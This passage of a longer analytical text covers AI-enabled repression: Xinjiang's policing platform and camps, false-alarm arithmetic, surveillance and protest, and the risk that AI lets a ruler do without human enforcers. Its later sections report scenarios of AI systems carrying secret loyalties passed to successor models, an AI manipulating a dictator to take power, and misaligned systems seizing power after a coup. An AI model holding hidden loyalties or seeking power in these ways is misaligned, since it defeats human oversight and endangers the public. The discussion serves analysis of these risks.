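The police rely on the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which pools data about Xinjiang's residents and sends officials the names of people to investigate. Officials use it through a mobile app. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app and had Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineer it. The researchers had no password and could not connect to the central system, so they could see what the app prompted officials to do but not how the platform weighed the data it received.

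Machines gather much of the data. Some street cameras recognise faces, and devices called wifi sniffers log nearby phones and computers. At some checkpoints people walk through "data doors" that secretly record their phones' identifying numbers. Petrol stations read number plates and make drivers swipe their identity cards before filling up. The platform also appears to draw on electricity meters and records of parcel deliveries.

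Officials collect the rest of the information in person. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 people from government offices and state companies to visit households regularly. They fill in a form on the app with details ranging from a resident's blood type to the colour of the family car, and the app files the answers under the resident's national identity number.

Most of the flagging that Human Rights Watch could see follows simple rules. If the person buying petrol for a car is not its registered owner, the platform alerts an official to investigate. It does the same when a household uses an unusual amount of electricity or a phone drops off the network. Officials may also have to question people because a relative has a new phone number. The app lists 36 types of person for special attention, including those who have stopped using a smartphone and those who avoid their neighbours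 and seldom use the front door.

An official who gets an electricity alert sees the dates and the meter reading, visits the household and picks a reason from a menu. The choices include new appliances, renovation, farming and "no explanation". The official then decides whether the police should investigate further.

A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin, who was studying abroad, described how such checks could go wrong. An official phoned her mother and asked how long she had had her phone number. When her mother said 11 years, the official said it was seven and accused her of lying. Her mother was frightened and hung up. She then used her son's identity card to buy a new SIM card and phoned Aylin with it. Two days later the authorities detained both mother and son.

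The platform also restricts people's movements. When a checkpoint detects someone on a list, officers receive an alert with instructions, which can be to collect information, hold the person for questioning or make an arrest at once. After the police released a man called Alim from detention, he set off an orange alarm at a shopping mall, and the police advised him to keep away from public places. The authorities can, as Human Rights Watch points out, restrict each person to a different degree and still let workers travel to where the economy needs them, an option that Gulag directors who were short of guards did not have.

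| Step | What the software does | What officials do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Records faces, phones, vehicles, fuel purchases and electricity use | Visit homes, search phones, fill in forms |
| Flagging | Applies rules and sends out names | Set the rules and report people they find suspicious |
| Investigating | Supplies the questions and the person's recent movements | Question the person and judge the answers |
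| Detaining | Sounds alarms and may recommend an arrest | Choose the measure and take the person away |

Supervisors use the same app to watch the officials. It records where they are when they file information and scores them on the tasks they complete.

### One week in June 2017

In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the China Cables, a set of leaked Chinese documents. One of them, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), comes from the Communist Party body in charge of the security campaign and covers the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017. That week the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", which meant the camps, put 706 in criminal detention, and placed 2,096 under surveillance. They reported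 that they could not detain another 5,508 for the time being.

| Prefecture | Flagged | Sent to camps | Criminally detained | Share locked up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 | none listed | 68% |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 | 542 | 92% |
| Kizilsu | 2,596 | 737 | 85 | 32% |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 | 79 | 58% |
| Total given | 24,412 | 15,683 | 706 | 67% |

The figures are rough. The counts for the four prefectures add up to 200 more than the total, and the outcomes leave out 419 people. The week may also have been unusual, but at that rate officials in the four prefectures would have sent about 815,000 people to camps in a year.

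The bulletin's figures suggest that officials still decided whom to detain, although James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents, told ICIJ that the platform substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgement. Officials in Hotan locked up nearly everyone the platform flagged to them, while those in Kizilsu locked up about a third. The platform may have flagged more serious cases in Hotan, but the Command blamed some of the poor results on half-hearted checking by local officials, which it would have had no reason to do if the software decided each case.

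The Command told officials to follow the software's labels closely. They were to choose among criminal detention, the camps, interrogation and surveillance according to how harmful a person's labels were, with harsher measures for people who had several. Some people still escaped these measures because of who they were. The bulletin lists public officials and university students as "difficult to handle".

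The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news". Mulvenon found that they matched every template for classified Chinese documents he had seen. In its assessment of Xinjiang, the UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), judged a number of leaked documents, including some of the China Cables, highly likely to be authentic, but used them only where other sources agreed.

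### The camps

The government calls the camps Vocational Education and Training Centres. In November 2017, Zhu Hailun, then Xinjiang's top security official, approved a manual for running them, which ICIJ also published. The manual required staff to double-lock the dormitory doors and prevent escapes during lessons, meals and toilet breaks. They were also told never to allow "abnormal deaths" and to let detainees phone their families every week, but many former detainees describe very different conditions.

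Under Zhu's manual, detainees earned points for "ideological transformation", study and discipline, and the points helped decide whether they could contact their families and when they could leave. Rewarding detainees for changing their beliefs, whereas managers at Norilsk gave prisoners extra bread for exceeding their work targets, suggests that the government did not build the camps mainly for the detainees' labour.

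OHCHR interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge of Xinjiang, 26 of whom said they had been detained or had worked in its detention facilities. Those who had been in the centres described armed guards, and none of them had been able to leave or see a lawyer. Most had stayed between two and 18 months without knowing how long they would be there. OHCHR also found allegations of torture and ill-treatment credible, according to UN News coverage that the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced in 2022.

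The reasons for detention were often trivial. OHCHR cites a leaked spreadsheet of 311 detainees from one district, which lists reasons such as having too many children, wearing a veil, or applying for a passport and then not leaving the country. Officials told some of OHCHR's interviewees that there was a quota to fill.

China says the centres were "schools by nature", that people could leave whenever they liked, and that the training prevented terrorism. It points out that Xinjiang had no terrorist attacks in the three years after the centres opened. That does not show that the camps prevented attacks, because the government introduced checkpoints, cameras and passport controls in the same period. OHCHR rejected the claim that attendance was voluntary. Police or courts sent people to the centres, and for some the only alternative was prison. The authorities began sending people there in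 April 2017, about 18 months before regional law explicitly allowed it.

Neither side's witnesses are a random sample of detainees. OHCHR's interviewees were willing to speak to the UN, and may have had worse experiences or more foreign contacts than most. The satisfied trainees in the government's videos spoke under its control, and former detainees told OHCHR that guards had instructed them to be positive in front of visitors. But Zhu's manual supports the former detainees on the central question of whether people could leave.

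Nobody outside the government knows how many people the camps held. In 2018 a UN committee heard credible reports of a million Uyghurs in detention, as ICIJ recounts in *About the China Cables investigation*. Some early estimates relied on weak evidence. The network Chinese Human Rights Defenders extrapolated from interviews with eight villagers. The German researcher Adrian Zenz started from a leaked table of almost 900,000 detainees, but outsiders could not check where the table came from. He later used firmer evidence, police files from Konasheher county, to calculate that more than 12% of its adults were in camps or prison in 2018. OHCHR could not confirm any total, but it concluded that the centres had held a substantial proportion of the region's Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities.

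The government says all the trainees had "graduated" by the end of 2019. Many camps seem to have closed, but the authorities also sent many people to prison. Xinjiang's prosecutors reported charging about 540,000 people between 2017 and 2021, a figure that includes people accused of ordinary crimes. OHCHR warned that the laws and policies behind the centres remained in place even if the centres had gone, as the trade magazine Just Style reported in *Supply chain scrutiny urged as report reveals Xinjiang human rights violations*.

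### Labour transfers

Some detainees went straight from a camp to a factory. In his manual, Zhu told officials to give people who had completed their first course three to six months of skills training and then find them jobs. The local police had to keep them in sight for a year afterwards.

A separate programme moves many more people, most of whom were never in a camp. Officials recruit villagers whom the government considers surplus to farming needs and place them in factories, on cotton farms or in other jobs. The programme is older than the camps. In a September 2020 white paper, the government reported an average of 2.76 million transfers a year between 2014 and 2019. Xinjiang's government planned 13.75 million between 2021 and 2025, or 2.75 million a year. The same person can be transferred, and counted, more than once. Most people stay within Xinjiang, but in 2020 the Australian Strategic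 Policy Institute estimated that at least 80,000 Uyghurs had gone to factories elsewhere in China since 2017.

The government presents the programme as poverty relief. In 2022, the UN's special rapporteur on slavery, an independent expert, acknowledged that the transfers might create jobs and raise incomes, but found signs of forced labour in many cases, according to Radio Free Asia's *UN report says treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang may be modern form*. He thought some cases might amount to enslavement and needed further independent analysis. The news site The Vibes, which covered the report in *Forced labour, possible enslavement in China's Xinjiang*, notes that special rapporteurs do not speak for the UN as a whole.

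Higher pay does not show that the work is voluntary, because a worker may earn more and still have been unable to refuse. Whether it is voluntary depends on what happens to villagers who say no. The police app lists 36 types of person, one of which is someone who, for no apparent reason, is unwilling to enjoy "policies that benefit the people" or fails to take part in activities that the local government organises. Human Rights Watch does not report that turning down a job puts someone in this category. But a villager who knew that neighbours had been sent to camps for wearing a beard would have good reason to fear refusing. If villagers accept jobs because of this fear, the transfers are forced labour, even if the factories are not fenced.

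This also makes individual cases hard to prove. An inspector can check a worker's contract and pay, but the worker cannot safely complain while the police are watching. Since June 2022 the United States has therefore presumed that any goods made even partly in Xinjiang involved forced labour, unless importers prove otherwise. In the same month a committee of the International Labour Organization, the UN agency that sets labour standards, deplored repressive measures against Uyghurs that harmed their job prospects, according to the EUFL Coalition's *CEDAW Submission* (2023). China ratified the agency's two main conventions against forced labour two months later.

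In its *Joint Statement to OHCHR*, the EUFL Coalition, an alliance that campaigns against Uyghur forced labour, found no credible evidence that China had by 2026 taken the steps OHCHR asked for in 2022. It also cites 2023 research indicating that the authorities had closed or repurposed many camps while intensifying the labour transfers. The coalition is not a neutral source, but its account fits the government's own transfer targets and its claim to have emptied the centres.

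A government that wanted work from these people would have good reasons to make this change. Camps need guards and food for detainees, who produce little while they sit in lessons. Transferred workers produce goods and live on their wages. Surveillance already covers the whole population, so using it to discourage one more worker from leaving costs little.

### The false-alarm problem

Suppose the police are looking for 2,500 terrorists among 25 million people. They have a test that identifies every terrorist but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag about 250,000 innocent people along with the 2,500 terrorists. About 99% of the people flagged will be innocent, even though the test is wrong about only 1% of innocent people, because there are about 10,000 innocent people for every terrorist.

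| Share of innocent people wrongly flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of the list that is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 250,000 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 25,000 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 2,500 | 50% |

A second test with the same 1% error rate would clear all but about 2,500 of the 250,000 innocent people, if its errors were independent of the first test's. In Xinjiang the official's visit could have been that second test, but officials had little freedom to clear anyone. In *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017), the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command told them to send anyone they could not yet clear of suspicion to "concentrated training". Innocent people would find it very hard to prove that they are not terrorists, so many would fail this test.

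The same bulletin reports that the platform had screened 1,869,310 Uyghur users of Zapya, a phone app for sending files without an internet connection (ICIJ, *How China targets Uighurs one by one for using a mobile app*). Many Muslims used the app to share the Quran. The screening produced a list of 40,557 people with "harmful" labels for officials to investigate one by one. The bulletin mentions only 32 people who had joined terrorist organisations. Even if all 32 were on the list, they would be fewer than one in 1,200 of the people on it.

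Individual officials have reason to accept such odds because they could be punished for releasing someone who later carries out an attack, while sending innocent people to a camp helps them meet their quota. Xinjiang's rules allow punishment for staff who fail in their counter-terrorism duties, including prosecution if they have committed a crime. Human Rights Watch adds that the campaign also detains officials it considers disloyal.

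The government faces a similar calculation. If the list has 100 innocent people for every terrorist, detaining everyone on it makes sense to a government that thinks a missed terrorist would harm it more than 100 wrongful detentions would. In a country with independent courts and newspapers, those detentions would lead to lawsuits, compensation and lost elections. In Xinjiang, the government faces little more than the expense of food and guards, the loss of detainees' work, and some foreign sanctions.

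Mistakes can even be useful to a government that rules by fear. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told ICIJ that part of the fear comes from not knowing "when you're not OK". Mistakes would undermine obedience under Shulman's lethal device, but detention in Xinjiang was only partly random, so people could lower their risk by giving up prayer, foreign apps and calls to relatives abroad. Because nobody knew exactly where the limits were, people had reason to stay well within them. Many people told Human Rights Watch that they no longer said anything of substance to their families or neighbours over the phone or online.

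The calculation also assumes that the government was looking only for terrorists. Human Rights Watch concluded that catching them was not a central goal of the platform, since most of the behaviour it flagged had no clear link to terrorism. If the aim was to make Uyghurs less religious and more loyal to the Party, the government would not have considered it a mistake to flag a man for his beard. By that standard the platform was much more accurate, and a better algorithm would still have flagged him.

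False alarms took up a lot of officials' time. One official said that colleagues had worked so hard to keep up with the platform that their eyes were red. Human Rights Watch doubted in 2019 that so much manual checking could continue indefinitely. AI that can read everyone's speech for less than a dollar a year per person would remove some of that work, although human officers would still have to make the arrests.

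### Whether the cameras reduce protest

It is impossible to tell from Xinjiang how much the technology contributed, because the government introduced camps, checkpoints and tens of thousands of extra police at about the same time. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, compared 9,267 reports of unrest across China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. Local authorities bought more facial recognition technology, and more high-resolution cameras to go with it, in the three months after unrest in their area.

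Unrest and police spending could both rise for some other reason, such as a local economic crisis. The economists therefore used the weather, because rain makes people less likely to protest but has no other obvious effect on whether police buy facial recognition. If purchases rise after weather that suits protesters, the protests are probably the cause.

The economists used the weather again to test whether the technology works. They found that good weather led to fewer extra protests where the authorities had already bought more facial recognition technology. As an invented example, if fine weather raised the number of protests from 10 to 14 in a city with little facial recognition, but only from 10 to 11 in a city with a lot of it, the technology would seem to have prevented three protests in the second city.

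The purchases also helped the companies that sold the technology. In the two years after a company won a government contract for facial recognition, it produced about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers. The economists conclude that autocracy and AI can strengthen each other. Unrest leads the government to buy AI, which reduces later unrest, and the contracts help companies develop better AI. This is evidence against the old hope that autocracies would fall behind because innovation needs political freedom, at least in a technology so useful to the police.

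The evidence on protest is less certain than the evidence on purchases. The count of unrest comes from news reports, and police who can break up a crowd quickly may also keep it out of the news. Cities also did not receive the technology at random. Those that bought more of it may have improved their policing in other ways at the same time, and the study's use of weather cannot separate the effect of the cameras from that of better-organised officers. The study also cannot show whether people stayed at home because they feared identification or because the police had already arrested the organisers.

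A study of ordinary local protests is also weak evidence about a national crisis. In November 2022 a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese people believed the covid lockdown had trapped the victims. Crowds protested in Urumqi, one of the most closely watched cities in the world, and then in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. The police used phone data to trace some protesters and detained a number of them, but within two weeks the government had dropped most of its covid restrictions.

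## A dictatorship that no longer needs human enforcers

In Xinjiang, human officers arrested the people whose names software supplied. A government that depends on officers can fall when they stop obeying, as Nicolae Ceauşescu's did in Romania in December 1989. He called a rally of about 100,000 people in Bucharest to condemn riots in another town, and the crowd told him to resign. He promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to clear the square. When protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force. Ceauşescu was under arrest within three days, and a firing squad shot him and his wife after a brief military trial.

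Some researchers worry that AI could give a ruler enforcers who never refuse. Such a ruler would be a case of human misuse.

### How dictators lose power

Few dictators fall the way Ceauşescu did. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Milan Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death or a constitutional process such as an election, and he could establish how 303 of them fell.

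| How the leader lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The insiders include ministers and party officials as well as soldiers. Leonid Brezhnev, for example, replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 without sending tanks anywhere.

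Svolik explains that an army strong enough to put down a rebellion is also strong enough to remove the ruler, so it can demand major concessions in return for its loyalty. The Honduran army won control of its own budget and senior appointments after it put a president in power in 1954. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia, who had taken power in a coup, kept his army small and badly equipped. That made another coup less likely, but in 2011 his army would not save him from a popular uprising.

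Uprisings have become a bigger threat to dictators since the Cold War. *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, extended Svolik's data to 2012 and found that coups fell from almost half of all leaders' exits from power in the 1960s and 1970s to less than a tenth in the last decade of the data, while revolts rose from 4% to 12%. These shares are much lower than Svolik's partly because they cover every exit, including elections and deaths in office. Insiders still removed more leaders than crowds did if decisions "behind closed doors" are counted. A revolt also usually needs some soldiers to stand aside, so the threats from insiders and from crowds both depend on what the enforcers do.

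A ruler needs the cooperation of civil servants and workers as well as enforcers. In March 1920 rebel troops marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, as chancellor, and the elected government fled. But civil servants would not carry out Kapp's orders, and a general strike shut down transport, power and water. He gave up after four days, although his troops still held the city.

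### What obedient machines would change

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could remove these checks. A head of state could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to him rather than to the law. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into systems that other people trust, and those systems could pass it on to the successors they help to design. Or a few people, such as the leaders of an AI company, could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

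A simple calculation shows why loyal machines would matter so much. Suppose that a president needs 20 commanders to help him seize power illegally, and that each has a 90% chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them do is

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12,

or 12%. Now suppose he replaces them with 20 copies of one AI system that has a 90% chance of obeying. The copies will probably all respond in the same way, so his chance of success is about 90%.

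Real commanders watch each other rather than deciding independently, and they join whichever side they expect to win, which is why coups often succeed or collapse within hours. The president may also be able to do without a few of them, but he still has to sound people out beforehand, and any of them could report him. If he used machines instead, he could skip those conversations.

A dictator would not need to automate the whole army. Davidson and his co-authors point out that a few battalions have been enough for past coups, as long as other units did not intervene. The limits of today's robots would also hinder a dictator less than a factory owner, because armed drones do not need robotic hands.

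The other people a ruler depends on would be harder to replace, and they would not all be replaced at once. Officials spend much of their time reading files and writing decisions, which suits present AI systems well. AI could also replace most informers and censors, because it can read everyone's speech at little cost. Police officers would last longer because arrests are physical work. Manual workers would probably last longest, if Cotra and Lee are right about mines and cable repairs. Even with AI officials and a drone army, Kapp would still have had no electricity once the workers went on strike.

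Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and want outside experts to check them for secret loyalties. They also suggest that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, so that nobody can direct enough of it alone to stage a coup. In the example above, if the president needed four independently built systems and each had a 90% chance of obeying, his chance would fall to about 66%, still much higher than with 20 human commanders. To lower it further, the suppliers would have to train their systems to refuse.

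Training for refusal has its own difficulty, because both sides in a constitutional crisis usually claim to be defending the constitution. If a president declares an emergency and a court rules the declaration void, a military AI has to follow one of them. A rule to always obey the courts would settle that case, but it would also give political factions a reason to fight over who appoints the judges.

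### Keeping power after seizing it

A ruler who seizes power in a coup must then keep it. Svolik distinguishes leaders whose allies can still remove them from "established autocrats", who have grown too strong for that. Established autocrats tend to last much longer, but they still lose power. A foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising removed Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died after a stroke.

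*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, lists the same three threats: foreign rivals, resistance at home, and succession. A stable totalitarian regime is one that lasts indefinitely because it has removed every force that could end it. No regime has come close to this. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years, and the Kim family has held North Korea since the 1940s.

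The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession matters most to whether a dictatorship lasts. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to relax after Mao. In extracts from his work on Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that such regimes last only if each new leader believes in the system as firmly as the previous one did. But a country that competes with freer ones has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they learn may weaken their belief. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is a move towards world government, which would have no rivals to learn from, and that the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession.

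Caplan had genetics partly in mind, since a regime might one day screen people for obedience. AI could be a more direct solution. 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could put an AI system in charge of the army and the police and order it to pursue his goals after his death. It would make many copies of itself and use error correction to keep them identical. Suppose it keeps three copies, each with a one in 1,000 chance of corruption in a given year, and repairs any damaged copy to match the other two. It loses the original only if at least two go wrong in the same year, and the chance of that is about

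3 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000003,

or once in more than 300,000 years, if the copies fail independently.

This protects the text of the program, but a faithful copy can still do something its author never expected. The United States has kept the exact words of its constitution since 1787, and judges still disagree about what they require. An AI system that took orders from a dictator in 2040 would have to apply them in 2140 to technologies and conflicts he had never heard of. Rivals could exploit its predictability if it applied them rigidly. If it used its own judgement, the regime would depend on that judgement instead of the dictator's.

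Foreign rivals are a bigger obstacle. AI would have to give one country a lead large enough to conquer or intimidate all the others, and those countries would expect the attempt. But a ruler might settle for less, and 80,000 Hours thinks the most likely route may be a regime that entrenches itself in one large country and leaves the rest of the world alone. That regime could buy or steal the technology instead of inventing it.

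### How much the estimates are worth

The charity's own estimate covers roughly the next century. It puts the chance that technology makes permanent rule possible at 25%, the chance that somebody then tries at 25%, and the chance that they succeed at 5%. Multiplied together, these give

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.003,

or 0.3%. The middle number looks low, since about half the world's countries are autocracies and some of their leaders have spent public money on trying not to die. Raising it to 75% triples the result to about 0.9%. Raising the chance of success to 20% as well takes it to almost 4%.

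Caplan's figure is higher but covers a longer period. He gives a 5% chance on Econlib (2008) that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly over ten centuries, that is about 0.5% a century. This is close to the charity's estimate, though the two concern different events because the charity also counts a regime that controls only one large country.

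80,000 Hours also quotes Caplan's conditional estimates, which are 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall and 25% if it falls to one. His overall figure of 5% implies that he gives a single world government at most a 0.05 / 0.25 = 20% chance. His estimate therefore depends mainly on a political forecast. He warns that people who want a world government to prevent other catastrophes could bring about a worse one. The charity agrees that this is a real risk, but thinks that controlling dangerous technologies may require stronger international institutions anyway.

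None of these numbers is very reliable. The researcher David Althaus quoted the charity's estimate as about 1 in 30,000, roughly a hundred times lower than its current figure. He thought the risk of a regime controlling a sizeable part of humanity's future was considerably higher than the estimate he quoted, and he questioned the charity's expectation that other countries would work hard to stop such a regime.

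### Why machines might make bad guards

The same features that make machines attractive to a dictator could ruin him, because 20 copies of a system that obey him together can also disobey him together. Human guards rarely turn on a ruler all at once, and he can usually find some who will defend him against the rest.

A comment on LessWrong's *AI-enabled coups* page argues that a person who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take that power for themselves. The person would have to trust the AI with the coup, and couldn't easily use other people to keep the AI in check, because they might stop the coup.

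The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that it would be easier for an AI to take power in a dictatorship, where it would only have to manipulate one suspicious man, than in a democracy, where it would have to get round courts, parliaments and newspapers. His example is Sejanus, who commanded the emperor Tiberius's guard and controlled much of the information that reached him after he withdrew to the island of Capri. Tiberius eventually heard a warning from another source and had Sejanus killed, but a ruler whose only sources are AI systems might never get such a warning.

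Even a loyal AI can endanger a dictator by giving him bad information. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI in an autocracy learns from data distorted by fear. People who expect punishment hide their opinions, so the system reports that they are content. Without elections or a free press to correct him, the ruler carries on with policies they hate.

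A dictator might still choose the machines. Suppose, for illustration, that human guards have a 5% chance of overthrowing him each year and machines have a 1% chance. Over 30 years, his chance of being overthrown would be 79% with human guards and 26% with machines. He could lower the risk from the machines further by having systems from different makers monitor each other, much as dictators have long kept a palace guard separate from the army. This works only if the systems do not share a fault or act together against him.

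A dictator's subjects would have less reason to welcome a revolt by the machines than one by people. When officers overthrow a dictator, the next government still needs soldiers and taxpayers. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that democracy followed 10% of successful coups and 45% of successful revolts. No such record exists for revolts by AI systems, which would have no obvious reason to hold an election.

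People who lose their jobs to AI could also threaten the regime, because they would have free time, a grievance and little to lose. The threat would be greatest during the transition to automation, while the ruler still needs some of them to keep the power stations running. Once nobody needs their work, they could no longer strike, and their protests would lose much of their power without human soldiers who might refuse to shoot. A ruler with reliable machines could then ignore them or pay them to stay quiet.

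### States that stop needing their citizens

The loss of bargaining power would matter even without a dictator. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and co-authors, argues that people could lose control of their societies without a coup or an AI rebellion. According to the paper, governments, companies and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. A state needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out its decisions. If AI does these jobs better, each institution has less reason to do what people want.

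This might happen through taxes. Suppose a state raises 80% of its revenue from people's wages and spending, and 20% from companies. A general strike would cost it most of its income. If automation changed those shares to 5% and 95%, a strike would cost it almost nothing, but the departure of one AI company could leave it without enough money to function. Ministers who wanted to keep the state solvent would therefore listen to the company.

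In this account, competition drives the result, as it does in Warwick's examples of share trading and automated missiles, and nobody intends it. The changes also reinforce each other, because companies that gain wealth can pay for lobbying and advertising, which make further automation easier.

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the law. He argues that investors in AI are betting on a fall in the value of human labour, and that governments are handing basic functions to systems that do not fit legal ideas such as intention and responsibility. In his view, authoritarian states are just as exposed as democracies. He overstates the legal problem, since courts have long held owners responsible for dogs and machinery, which have no legal personality either. His point about dependence is stronger, because a government can punish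 a company only if it can manage without the company's systems in the meantime.

Oil states are the closest test of how governments treat people they depend on less, because they rely on oil revenue instead of taxes. Many are autocracies, including Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, which still spend heavily on their citizens but treat the foreign workers they depend on much worse. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one. So a state that doesn't need its citizens' taxes can still look after them, at least if its institutions were sound beforehand or its rulers fear unrest. The comparison is too optimistic in one respect, because even the richest oil state needs human police and soldiers.

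The Gulag is a problem for the argument that people have a say when the state needs their work. Stalin's government needed an enormous amount of labour and gave the workers no say, which shows that being needed helps people only when they can withhold what the state needs.

Critics also note that democracies spend more on pensioners than on almost any other group, because pensioners vote, even though they do little paid work and seldom fight. Defenders of the theory reply that votes count only while officials and soldiers respect the result. That is true, but the danger then again depends on a villain who decides to ignore an election.

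Another objection is that people would have AI too. If AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, ordinary citizens could ask them which policies would leave them powerless, and could vote or invest accordingly. Many would also own shares in AI companies through their pensions. This is a good reason to expect people to notice the process, but a weaker reason to expect them to stop it, since a country can see the danger and still fear what will happen if it alone holds back. The outcome would probably depend on how much power people still had when they decided to act.

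### What governments already do with simpler systems

Governments can do harm with less advanced AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems in six countries. It traces each through ten stages, from original idea to present use, and looks for features that help a government coerce people or avoid scrutiny.

| System | Country and use | Example of what the researchers report |
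|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States, number-plate cameras | Police must record why they search, but often write something vague |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom, finding suspects | Operators have wide discretion |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands, welfare fraud | In tests it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
| Lavender | Israel, choosing military targets in Gaza | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target |
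| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China, policing Xinjiang | Simple rules select people for detention |
| Sfera | Russia, paying for the Moscow metro by face | By 2022 it had led to the detention of 141 people over protests |

The researchers expected the harmful features to differ between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear division. They also concluded that the harm did not depend on highly capable models. Lavender, for example, reportedly had an error rate of 10%, so a list of 1,000 targets would include about 100 mistakes. According to investigative reports, the analysts checked only that each target was male, which would have caught few of those mistakes. The Israeli army says its analysts verify that targets meet the requirements of international law.

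Six cases cannot show how common such harm is. The researchers chose systems with enough public documentation in English and left the features that limit abuse for later work. That omission matters when comparing countries, because SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam dropped after checks for bias, is the only one of the six systems that officials are known to have formally scrapped. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) also describes a difference that is not visible in the headline finding. Surveillance and arrests ahead of protests stood out in the Chinese and Russian systems, while safeguards that existed mainly on paper were more of a problem in the American and Israeli ones.

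People still carried out the arrests and the attacks in these cases. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, an earlier paper by Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025), lists the absence of any human in the loop as a common feature of modern surveillance, but officials remained involved in the six systems and did little to question the software. Weak AI is enough to help willing enforcers, but a ruler whose enforcers are unwilling would need much better machines.

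In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 73% said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. Even more, 86%, said this about false information, such as faked videos. The survey question measured concern, not likelihood, so a researcher who thought such control improbable but terrible could have given the same answer as one who expected it. AI experts also have no special knowledge of how dictatorships survive.

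Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons suggests that future refusals may come from the companies that supply AI. Romanian soldiers could see the crowd before they decided not to shoot, but a company that supplies an autonomous weapon has to set limits in a contract or in the system's training, perhaps years before the weapon is used. The government can also look for a less demanding supplier. A refusal will be more effective if the company's system is so much better than others that the government cannot replace it. But the company's leaders would then have sole access to powerful AI, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar list among the ways to stage a coup.

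## Work directed by software today

An employer who uses software to direct people has an easier task than a dictator, because the threat of dismissal is usually enough to make workers obey. In *Manna* (2003), Marshall Brain imagined how much control that threat could give an employer.

In the novel, software called Manna runs a chain of fast-food restaurants by telling each worker through a headset what to do next. It times every task, and a worker who spends 4 minutes 10 seconds on a job that takes others 3 minutes 30 hears the word "lagging". Manna fires people who lag consistently. When one of the narrator's friends arrives late for the third time, the voice in his headset waits until half an hour into his shift, then sends him to the back of the store, where a security guard has his dismissal papers.

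A harsh manager could do much of this in one restaurant. Manna becomes far more powerful when it directs about half of all American workers and employers exchange its records of how each person performed. Suppose that a dismissed worker applies to ten employers who judge him separately, and that each has a 20% chance of hiring him. His chance of finding work is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89,

or 89%. If all ten rely on the same record, they in effect make one decision instead of ten, and his chance is 20%. Workers who know this come in at ten minutes' notice whenever Manna calls. They also accept the minimum wage, since any other employer with Manna would pay the same. They resemble the paid workers with no other employer in the Gulag comparison, who cost less per unit of output than any prisoner.

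Companies use Manna to save money, and the software has no goals of its own. One executive makes $100 million a year. Once computers can see well enough for robots to take over the work, the government moves the unemployed into cheap housing blocks that they have almost no way to leave, feeds them and puts contraceptives in their water. They are confined once their labour is no longer needed, whereas the machines in Warwick's scenario confine people to use their labour. The novel also describes a community in Australia that has similar technology and shares what it produces, so Brain blames the ownership of the machines more than the machines themselves.

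Burger King is testing a headset that can recite recipes, warn managers when stock is low and track how friendly staff are to customers (Durbin, 2026, *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*). It does far less than Manna, the fictional system that gives workers orders and fires them.

### How Amazon sets the pace

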